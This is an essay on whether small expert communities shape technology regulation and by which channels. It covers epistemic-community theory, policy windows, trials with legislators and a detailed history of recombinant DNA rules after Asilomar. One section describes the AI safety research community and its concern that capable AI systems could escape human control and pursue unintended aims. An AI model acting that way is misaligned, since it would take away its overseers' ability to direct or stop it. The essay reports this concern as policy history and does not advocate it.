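# Do small expert communities shape technology regulation, and through which channels?

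## Expert communities, regulation and the routes between them

Governments seldom regulate a technology without consulting experts. Chemists advise on pollution limits, physicians on drug licensing, and physicists on arms treaties. Political scientists have long asked how much difference this advice makes. Since the early 1990s, many have studied the question using the concept of an "epistemic community", a network of experts, usually small, who agree on a problem, its causes and what governments should do about it. Such networks have pressed for rules on genetic engineering, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now pressing for rules on it. Whether such small groups shape regulation, and through which channels, is still disputed.

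Expert influence is hard to isolate partly because experts are nearly everywhere. The US federal government had about 1,000 advisory committees at the beginning of 2025, 273 of them in the health department and its agencies, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*. With so many specialists at hand, almost any new regulation will resemble something one of them wanted. Governments can also dismiss their advisers. By August 2026 the Trump administration had terminated more than 100 science-focused committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), and NASA lost more than half of its advisory boards, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

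Counting experts is a poor way to measure their influence. The number of scientific and technical staff in the US government almost doubled between 1954 and 1983, from 123,927 to 238,041. Yet the studies of American science policy that the political scientist Peter Haas reviewed in 1992 found that scientists had, at best, "slight and transitory" effects on what the government did.

### What an epistemic community is

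The standard definition comes from the same essay, Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on experts and international policy. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, that is, an account of what produces the problem and how a policy would change it;
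- standards of evidence, by which they judge one another's claims;
- a policy aim, which they pursue in the belief that it will make people better off.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Keynesian economists could form one, whereas economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but no political aim.

Lobbies and social movements lack some of the four features that define an epistemic community in Haas's scheme. Their members share interests or values, but no agreed account of causes tested by common standards. In Haas's example, whale biologists argued with both the managers of the whaling industry and environmental campaigners. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, and a lobby to carry on. This test is demanding, and nobody can apply it until such findings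 appear. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross (2013) answers in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, suspects that some experts are simply pursuing their own personal or professional interests.

Haas describes three steps by which such a community gains influence. The first is uncertainty, when officials face a problem so technical that they cannot foresee the results of their choices and sometimes cannot tell where their own interests lie. Often it takes a crisis for them to notice how little they understand. In the second step, they turn to specialists for an interpretation, which Haas insists is more than raw data because the experts' own view of the world shapes it. By explaining which options would fail, the experts narrow the range from which politicians choose. The last step is institutionalisation, when members of the community take posts in ministries, advisory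 bodies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine and can outlive the crisis.

This process can fail at each step. Officials who think they already understand a problem do not ask experts for help. Haas concedes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, in the same journal issue, found that agreement among specialists mattered only in areas removed from political conflict. Later research, which Cross summarizes in a table, adds that experts persuade more easily when they can reach the top decision-makers, arrive early enough to set the terms of debate, have respected quantitative data, and make proposals that fit existing institutional norms.

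Cross also discusses more fundamental criticisms. David Toke argues that governments may handle a crisis better than experts do. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts need political allies to have influence, and so end up bargaining like everybody else. There is little evidence that might settle these arguments. In *Epistemic Communities*, a handbook chapter written about twenty years after Haas's essay, Dunlop (2025) found relatively few studies that explicitly test the framework.

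### How an account of a problem becomes a rule

Experts have to describe a problem before they can change a rule, and every description leaves something out. Communication scholars call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 2015; first published in 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them stand out, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. In one of the essay's examples, from opinion surveys on AIDS, most people supported the rights of those who had the disease when the question presented it as a civil rights issue, but most supported compulsory testing when the question presented it as a public health issue. An expert community's framing is its account of the problem, the cause and the kind of remedy needed.

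Framings rarely enter the law intact, and the change they undergo on the way is called translation. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a similar process, "transcoding", in which advocates rework technical solutions until they are politically feasible. In the European Union's water policy, for example, experts went back and forth between what the water needed and what politicians could accept. Sometimes translation repeatedly removes the same part of a framing, which marks a translation limit. Signé reports a finding that may indicate such a limit for AI. Public attention to AI on social media moved the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. Translation can also add to a framing, as when a legislature goes further than the experts asked.

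Experts' influence also depends on timing. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which the three meet. Proposals to reform American law on oil spills had long been deadlocked in the legislature when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. A window gets an issue onto the agenda but does not guarantee a law. Signé notes that later scholars separate the window in which politicians take up an issue from the one in which they adopt a measure, because adoption depends on vetoes, party numbers and bargaining, where experts have less to offer.

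The Exxon Valdez spill was also a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who made Kingdon's loose phrase measurable, defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or suggests future harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. He calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, point out that school shootings in the United States attract attention but seldom change the law. They also conclude that COVID-19 does not fit the definition, because it came on slowly and experts had expected something like it. Experts who warn of a slow or unfamiliar danger may therefore wait a long time for an event that supports their case.

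When officials do take up expert work, they can use it for different purposes. Carol Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised on AcaWiki, sorts the uses of social research into seven models. Three of them matter most for regulation.

In the first, officials use research to make a decision. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear and timely findings, and no strong opposing political interest. Commissioned studies did sometimes settle decisions, though usually minor ones.

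In the second, which Weiss called enlightenment, research changes how people see a problem. Concepts enter general discussion gradually over the years, and no single study leads to any single rule. Weiss thought social research usually had its effect this way. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to solve it, a line Conaway singles out in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. A striking but mistaken idea can spread through enlightenment as easily as a sound one.

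The third use is justification. Officials want support for a decision they have already made, or an agency wants a study to cite when critics attack it. Haas also noticed this and added that officials can blame the experts if the policy fails. But experts brought in to justify a policy sometimes change it in ways the politicians had not planned. From outside, all three uses can look the same, with a committee, a report and then a rule.

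### Six channels

A channel is a route by which an expert community's ideas reach a rule. Six of them recur in the history of technology regulation.

- Experts write the rules themselves. Molecular biologists did this in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and AI companies have done it in their safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them.
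- Panels of scientists assess the evidence for governments, as they did on the ozone layer.
- Experts advise from inside government and keep in touch with their counterparts abroad, as specialists in nuclear arms control did during the Cold War.
- Experts try to fix the definition of the technology or the danger, on which the reach of a law depends. Nanotechnology is the older case, and legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk are a recent one.
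- Experts warn of a technology before anyone has built it. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules, are an example.
- Experts use public alarm, through resignations, open letters and the publicity that follows an accident.

Communities combine these channels, but not all of them depend on a policy window. Scientists can start drafting their own rules without one, while public alarm achieves little unless one is open. Assessments and early warnings probably work mostly through enlightenment, so their effects are slower and harder to trace.

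### AI safety researchers

AI safety, in its simplest definition, is any research that aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and then question it. The community that has campaigned for regulation is narrower. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace it to the early 2000s and to three overlapping interests: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight; and the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. The community grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, much of it outside universities, and its members now work in AI companies, academia and policy organisations. Their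 main concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They argue that a sufficiently capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. This worry is older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the dominance of the machine nearer.

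Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, though their definition is looser than Haas's and requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The community clearly has the values, causal story and policy aim on Haas's list. It also has recognised expertise. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who have all warned of the danger, are among the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The community is weakest on standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites its heavy reliance on trust and reputation as something to correct. The field also has a protest wing, where it is hard to distinguish an expert community from a social movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes its street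 demonstrations against the race to build more powerful AI.

Observers disagree about what these researchers have achieved. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits them with the spread of national AI safety institutes and international summits. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cited a US Senate roadmap with a section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of their relevance, but considered their impact uncertain. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compared the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 and concluded that the community had failed to gain lasting influence in either country because competition between the two pushed its concerns aside. Some insiders are also dissatisfied. According to the forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 "cracked open a brief window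 of attention", but policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks.

### Four questions for every case

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they are answers to four different questions: whether an expert community created new institutions, got an issue onto the agenda, produced lasting policy, or diagnosed the problem correctly.

1. Does the rule name the problem that the experts named?
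2. Did it adopt their remedy?
3. Would it have come anyway?
4. Did it last?

The first two questions concern translation. One can answer them by comparing the text of a rule with what the experts said before it existed. Haas advises looking for a community's beliefs in its early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures. The two answers can differ, since a law might name loss of control as a danger but require only a report about it.

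The third question is about counterfactual influence, the difference between the rule a government adopted and the one it would have adopted without the experts. Haas advises researchers to identify believable alternatives that the experts closed off, look for other explanations, and compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. For a single rule, this seldom yields more than a judgement of likelihood. Researchers have since tried other methods, including experiments with policymakers.

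For the fourth, Haas recommends studying the years before, during and after a community's activity. The rule has to last, whether or not the experts keep their standing. Cross recounts how specialists persuaded governments in the 1980s and early 1990s to bring services such as banking and telecommunications into the world trade agreement. The specialists' influence waned once the governments were convinced, but trade in services stayed in the agreement.

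## How expert influence is tested, and what trials with policymakers found

Researchers cannot observe what rule a government would have adopted without its experts, so they have to infer it by comparing governments, reconstructing how a decision was made or, in a few recent studies, randomly choosing which politicians hear from researchers. The randomised trials provide the strongest evidence, but so far only about small matters.

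### Comparing governments and tracing decisions

Haas recommended comparing the same government over time, and comparing countries with and without an active expert community. If officials begin to describe a problem in the experts' terms only after the experts have reached them, the experts may be the reason. But neither comparison isolates the experts' influence. An election or an accident may change a government's position in the same years, and experts may be most active where politicians already lean towards regulation. The absence of a rule doesn't prove that experts failed, either. Haas mentions international commodity agreements, where efforts to coordinate collapsed after new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

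In process tracing, a researcher studies a single decision by listing each step that must have happened if the experts had influence, then searching documents and interviews for evidence of it. Löblová (2016), in *Halted Diffusion*, draws four such steps from the early work on epistemic communities: a community forms; it spreads its views; its members take government posts or keep informing the people who hold them; and officials adopt the community's preferences and act on them. If a ministry had settled on a rule before any of the experts contacted it, these steps cannot explain the rule, however closely it resembles their proposals.

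Tracing also requires knowing who belongs to the community. Christensen (2020), in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*, objects that scholars rarely have the detailed evidence about people's beliefs that this requires, and often call a group an epistemic community without checking that it is one. Christensen would rather treat experts as one kind of actor among others and ask how much influence they had.

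Another problem is that most studies look at one episode in which experts plainly mattered. Löblová traces this habit to the early 1990s, when scholars of international relations assumed that states would fail to cooperate and set out to explain the surprising successes. But if researchers study only successful communities, every trait those communities share will look like a cause of their success, even if failed communities had it too. Even Anthony Zito, a sceptic whose study of European acid rain policy Cross summarises, deliberately chose a case in which experts should have found it easy to gain influence.

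### A success in Poland and a failure in the Czech Republic

Löblová's own study of health technology assessment includes a case where experts failed to get the agency they wanted. Health technology assessment evaluates what a drug, device or procedure does for patients and what it costs, which helps public insurers decide whether to pay for it. The practice dates from the 1970s, when hospitals began buying expensive CT scanners. An international community of health economists, statisticians and physicians grew up around it and wanted governments to set up agencies to carry it out. National groups formed in Poland around 2002 and in the Czech Republic around 2011. Poland established its agency in 2005, but the Czechs debated one between 2011 and 2013 and dropped the idea.

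Löblová concluded from documents and interviews with 66 people in the two countries that the two communities were comparable and had worked in similar ways. The Polish experts ran workshops and training for officials. Löblová (2018) recounts in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that when some of these experts gained influence in the health ministry, they persuaded the minister that assessment would solve two urgent problems: complying with a European directive and defining the basic package of health services. The Czech experts found no such opening because the politicians did not want their advice.

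Löblová therefore replaces Haas's starting condition, uncertainty, with demand for expertise. The Polish agency came out of routine policymaking, where officials were fairly sure of what they were doing. Policymakers may want experts to solve a problem, to make a decision look legitimate, or to support a position they already hold. In the Czech case, Löblová found that the interests of everyone else involved hardly mattered as long as the politicians saw no need for expertise.

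The comparison is stronger evidence than another success story would be, because the policy and the experts were similar in both countries but the outcomes differed. However, it covers only two countries, which made their decisions several years apart. Demand for advice is also hard to observe separately from the outcome, since a minister who adopts the experts' plan will seem in hindsight to have wanted advice. The Polish experts had also helped create that demand by training officials and tying their proposal to problems the minister already had.

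### Trials with mayors and legislators

In a trial, researchers choose at random which politicians to offer advice, so it doesn't go only to those who were going to act anyway. The clearest evidence that research can change policy comes from a trial in Brazil, described in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). Working with a national association of municipalities, the researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at its 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several studies that had found such letters work. When the researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group reported sending the letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points.

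Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by roughly four percentage points. The policy was cheap and simple, and Brazilian mayors can do much without others' approval. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

A companion experiment measured demand for research by offering 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. They trusted large studies more than small ones and revised their own estimates towards the findings, though about a quarter did not revise theirs at all. However, these studies measured the effects of programmes that others had already tried, and researchers who warn of losing control of a future AI system have no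 comparable evidence to offer.

In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a closer relationship in a trial with 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers. In 2019 they randomly assigned some of the offices to a programme on child and family policy, while the others received publicly available research materials. Programme staff first asked each office what it needed to know, then arranged meetings with researchers they had trained for the purpose. Afterwards, the programme offices valued research for understanding issues, a use Weiss called enlightenment, 7% more highly than the control offices did. They did not value it more for making particular decisions or defending a position. In the first six months, 23% more programme offices than control offices introduced bills containing research language.

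Research language in a bill is a weak sign of influence. The coders counted bills that merely called for a study as well as those that cited findings, and they counted every such bill introduced, whether or not it passed. The programme began with the offices' own questions, so the trial did not test what happens when experts bring a warning that nobody requested. Guillot-Wright and Oliver point out in *Improving the Influence of Evidence* that good evaluations of such programmes are still scarce.

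The evidence on AI is thinner. In the trial behind *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The researchers ran the trial in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and used clicks to measure interest, according to The Living Library. Stories drew as much interest as expert information, and legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harm as in economic competitiveness, the researchers report in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

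That is awkward for a community whose authority rests on expertise, at least when it is trying to get legislators' attention. It can be reconciled with the finding that public discussion of AI's ethics did not move the agenda of Congress, because clicking takes a legislator little effort, whereas adding an issue to the agenda displaces another. There appears to be no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers briefed legislators on AI and then tracked what the legislators did.

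Trials of this kind measure the effect of one more contact between researchers and politicians. They are badly suited to measuring the slow spread of an idea. If an idea has already reached the whole legislature, the control group has heard it too, so the trial will show no effect even if the idea has changed everyone's mind.

### Which science the parties cite

Citation counts cover far more decisions than any trial, but they measure only which research people mention. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. The share of documents citing any science grew from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those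 from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times, on average, in the next two-year term, so the difference does not come only from committees handling different subjects.

The parties also cite different research. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once and so could not be shared, but the gap remains without them. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, both parties had cited 31%, compared with an expected 59%. Furnas and colleagues give the example of two think-tank papers on the minimum wage. The left-leaning paper cited research on how the gains are distributed,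 while the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 studies they cited appeared in both.

Research cited by both parties tends to be older and more heavily cited by other scientists, and is less often a preprint, a paper released before peer review. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, also found that shared citations are especially rare in computer science, at only 20 to 25% of the rate expected by chance. This is discouraging for AI safety researchers, whose field is young and developed largely outside universities. However, the documents studied end in 2021, before most of the legislation on advanced AI. Citation is also a poor measure of influence, because a committee can cite a paper to defend a decision it has already made, or follow an adviser whose papers it never cites.

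### What makes experts succeed

Scholars have proposed a dozen or so conditions under which experts succeed. Löblová complains that the list mixes experts' circumstances with what they do and what kind of group they are. Most of the conditions come from case studies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Many case studies support uncertainty among policymakers, Haas's original condition for expert influence, but the Polish agency shows that experts can succeed without it. Uncertainty may also not be enough, because officials who do not understand a technology can put off the decision or ask the companies that make the technology.

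The demand explanation has better support. It comes from a comparison that includes a failure, and it fits the behaviour of the Brazilian officials who paid for findings. But researchers could only use it to make predictions if they measured demand before the decision, as Hjort and colleagues did with lottery tickets, and nobody seems to have done this for a contested regulation.

Cross hypothesizes that a more cohesive expert community has more influence, because a group that presents a single position appears to have reached a reasoned consensus. Cross also suggests that members' relationships and shared professional standards matter even more than their expertise, since these help the group overcome its disagreements. Löblová studied two communities that were each united around the same beliefs, and only one got the agency it wanted, so cohesion cannot be sufficient. Whether it is necessary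 is the more important question for AI, where prominent experts disagree about the danger itself.

In case studies, experts also tend to have more influence when they arrive early enough to set the terms of debate. Zito concluded that European experts have the most influence while nobody yet knows what a change will cost, though this comes from the case Zito had picked as an easy one. None of the trials varied the timing of the advice.

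Finally, experts are supposed to do better on technical questions than on political ones. The citation data are consistent with this, but they also suggest that few subjects are reliably free of politics, since Democratic committees cited more science than Republican ones in 15 of 17 policy areas. An issue is also usually least partisan before most politicians have noticed it, when few of them want advice. AI may be leaving that stage. Schiff writes in *How new issues become polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but later developments have cast doubt on whether it will stay that way.

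## Scientists who wrote their own rules: recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In the mid-1970s the molecular biologists who had developed the technique also wrote the first safety rules for it, and the US government made those rules a condition of research funding.

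### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, fearing that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the work involving *E. coli*. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975, recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

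In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* in July 1974 and asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

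The eleven signatories also urged caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They asked NIH, the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". But unlike the biologists who now warn about mirror bacteria, they worried about experiments that laboratories could already do.

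The letter framed the problem as the possible escape of a new organism from a laboratory, the cause as the unpredictable behavior of such organisms, and the remedy as guidelines written with expert advice. Researchers everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, people chosen by the session chairmen, and experts who could help judge the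 hazards. Berg settled the final list. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the conference ended.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reports that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. One working group nevertheless used its report to warn about military uses and recommend an international ban. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

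That evening a panel of lawyers described what could happen to a scientist whose organism harmed somebody. One, Roger Dworkin, suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over recombinant DNA research. In Fredrickson's account, this alarmed the scientists and made them determined to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The next day, as the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

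The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most research could resume under one of four levels of precaution, with strict requirements at first that would be relaxed as knowledge improved. The participants recommended postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also foresaw serious problems if industry, medicine or agriculture used the technique on a large scale, but left most of these for later.

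### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) lists 14 committee members. Eight of them had been at Asilomar, and only one, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine.

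Fredrickson also submitted the draft to a second advisory committee, which met in public in February 1976 with added consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced (NIH, 1976). Turning the scientists' recommendations into guidelines had therefore made their remedy stricter without changing their account of the problem.

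The guidelines combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used bacteria that would die if they got out. The levels of biological containment were based on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
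| P3 | A laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain |
| EK2 | Weakened strains, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety tests in animals had confirmed |

Suppose that a laboratory wanted to isolate a gene from a chicken. The researchers would first check the list of forbidden experiments, which included work with the genes for powerful toxins and the release of any recombinant organism into the environment. Their project was not on the list. In a "shotgun" experiment, they would cut up all the chicken's DNA and put the mixture of fragments into *E. coli*, which might insert unknown and harmful genes along with the one they wanted. Shotgun experiments with bird DNA required P3 and EK2 containment.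 Once the researchers had isolated bacteria carrying only the desired fragment, and had shown that it was harmless, they could move down to P2 and EK1. If they instead purified the fragment to 99% before inserting it, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, they could drop one step on either scale.

The rules made monkey DNA much harder to work with, because the committee thought it more likely to carry viruses that infect humans. A shotgun experiment with it required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. But by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, and only a few laboratories met the P4 standard. Singer acknowledged that the risk estimates were speculative, which was why the levels started high. AI companies' safety frameworks similarly require stronger safeguards for models judged more dangerous.

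NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe their containment, and a biohazards committee at their university certified the facilities. The scientists who reviewed the application for NIH then checked the hazard estimate and the containment. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues that this worked because federal agencies paid for most of the research, so scientists who broke the rules risked their funding. In 1980, for example, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

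The same mechanism limited the guidelines' reach. At first they bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

### Why Congress passed no law

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Kennedy proposed a commission on scientific breakthroughs in 1975, but the bill failed. Pressure for a law returned in 1977, some of it from biologists. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules covering both universities and industry. They wanted to avoid a patchwork of local restrictions.

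They turned against the bills after seeing the other provisions. The Senate bill would have created an 11-member national commission that included six non-biologists. Opponents argued that nobody had found any actual hazard and that a costly new bureaucracy would obstruct basic research.

Preemption, the overriding of local rules by federal law, caused a further split. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard University lobbied for it and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and Paul Rogers, the sponsor of the original bill, drew up an alternative. Other supporters of regulation wanted cities to remain free to set stricter standards. Congress passed none of the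 bills.

The biologists' lobbying contributed to this outcome, but it is hard to say how much, because the supporters of a law disagreed among themselves and scientific opinion about the danger was changing in the same months. The lobbying does show that an expert community may have to enter ordinary politics to keep control of rules it has written. The biologists were defending existing guidelines, so they only needed Congress not to pass a law.

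### What Cambridge did instead

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did pass a law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces it to Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Several Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe a university meeting about the plan. A local newspaper ran a cover story in June 1976, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but he reasonably asked why such work should take place in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

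The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who later wrote a history of the controversy. The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with extra safeguards. The ordinance that followed banned P4 experiments, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. Because it rested on the city's power to protect public health, it applied regardless of who funded the research.

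Time's *Doomsday*, published that year, described the city's rules as only slightly stricter than NIH's. Local biologists found them more burdensome than that. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city prohibited work NIH allowed, and some Harvard researchers had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. Still, after months of study, a board made up largely of laypeople had reached a conclusion close to the experts' own.

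### Relaxing the rules

NIH did not substantially relax the guidelines until the end of 1978. Walters blames the delay partly on the guidelines, which called for yearly reviews but set no clear procedure for changing them. Around this time, the government enlarged the advisory committee to include more people from outside science. NIH relaxed the guidelines faster in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

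Scientists based their case for relaxing the rules on three kinds of evidence. In 1977, specialists at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of K-12 turning into a harmful gut pathogen. Researchers also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which made their hybrids look less unusual. As laboratories gained experience, no accident or illness confirmed the original fears.

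The first argument was good but applied to only one strain. The absence of accidents was weaker evidence of safety in the early years, because the guidelines had forbidden or tightly confined the experiments thought most dangerous. Fredrickson also saw this difficulty. The experiments that scientists had restricted at Asilomar were the ones that could have shown whether the restrictions were necessary. Decades of wider use have since provided much better evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA research is safe.

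The biologists met Haas's test of an epistemic community, since they changed their position when the evidence changed. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, worried that the rules were loosening too slowly, and in 1980 and 1981 some of the other organisers supported abolishing the committee or making the guidelines voluntary. But looser rules also made their work easier, so this was a weaker test than evidence of real danger would have been.

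The rules have lasted in a milder form, and compliance with the guidelines is still a condition of NIH funding, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. For commercial products, however, the government divided responsibility among existing agencies under existing laws in the 1980s, and it based regulation mainly on a product's characteristics and much less on the technique used to make it, according to Wolt and Wolf (2018) in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. The technique had been the scientists' original concern.

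### Responsible self-government or a narrowed question

Many biologists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility. Imperiale and Casadevall call the guidelines a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks the delay was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. The rules probably also improved laboratory safety in general. Many newcomers to molecular biology had little training with pathogens, and some laboratories still drew viral cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

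Yet the rules could not be shown to work, because the danger they guarded against turned out to barely exist. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so one of the two barriers would have held less well than planned. In a 1977 television interview reported by Distillations, Berg defended his decision as right for its time but did not know what he would say if he had to decide again.

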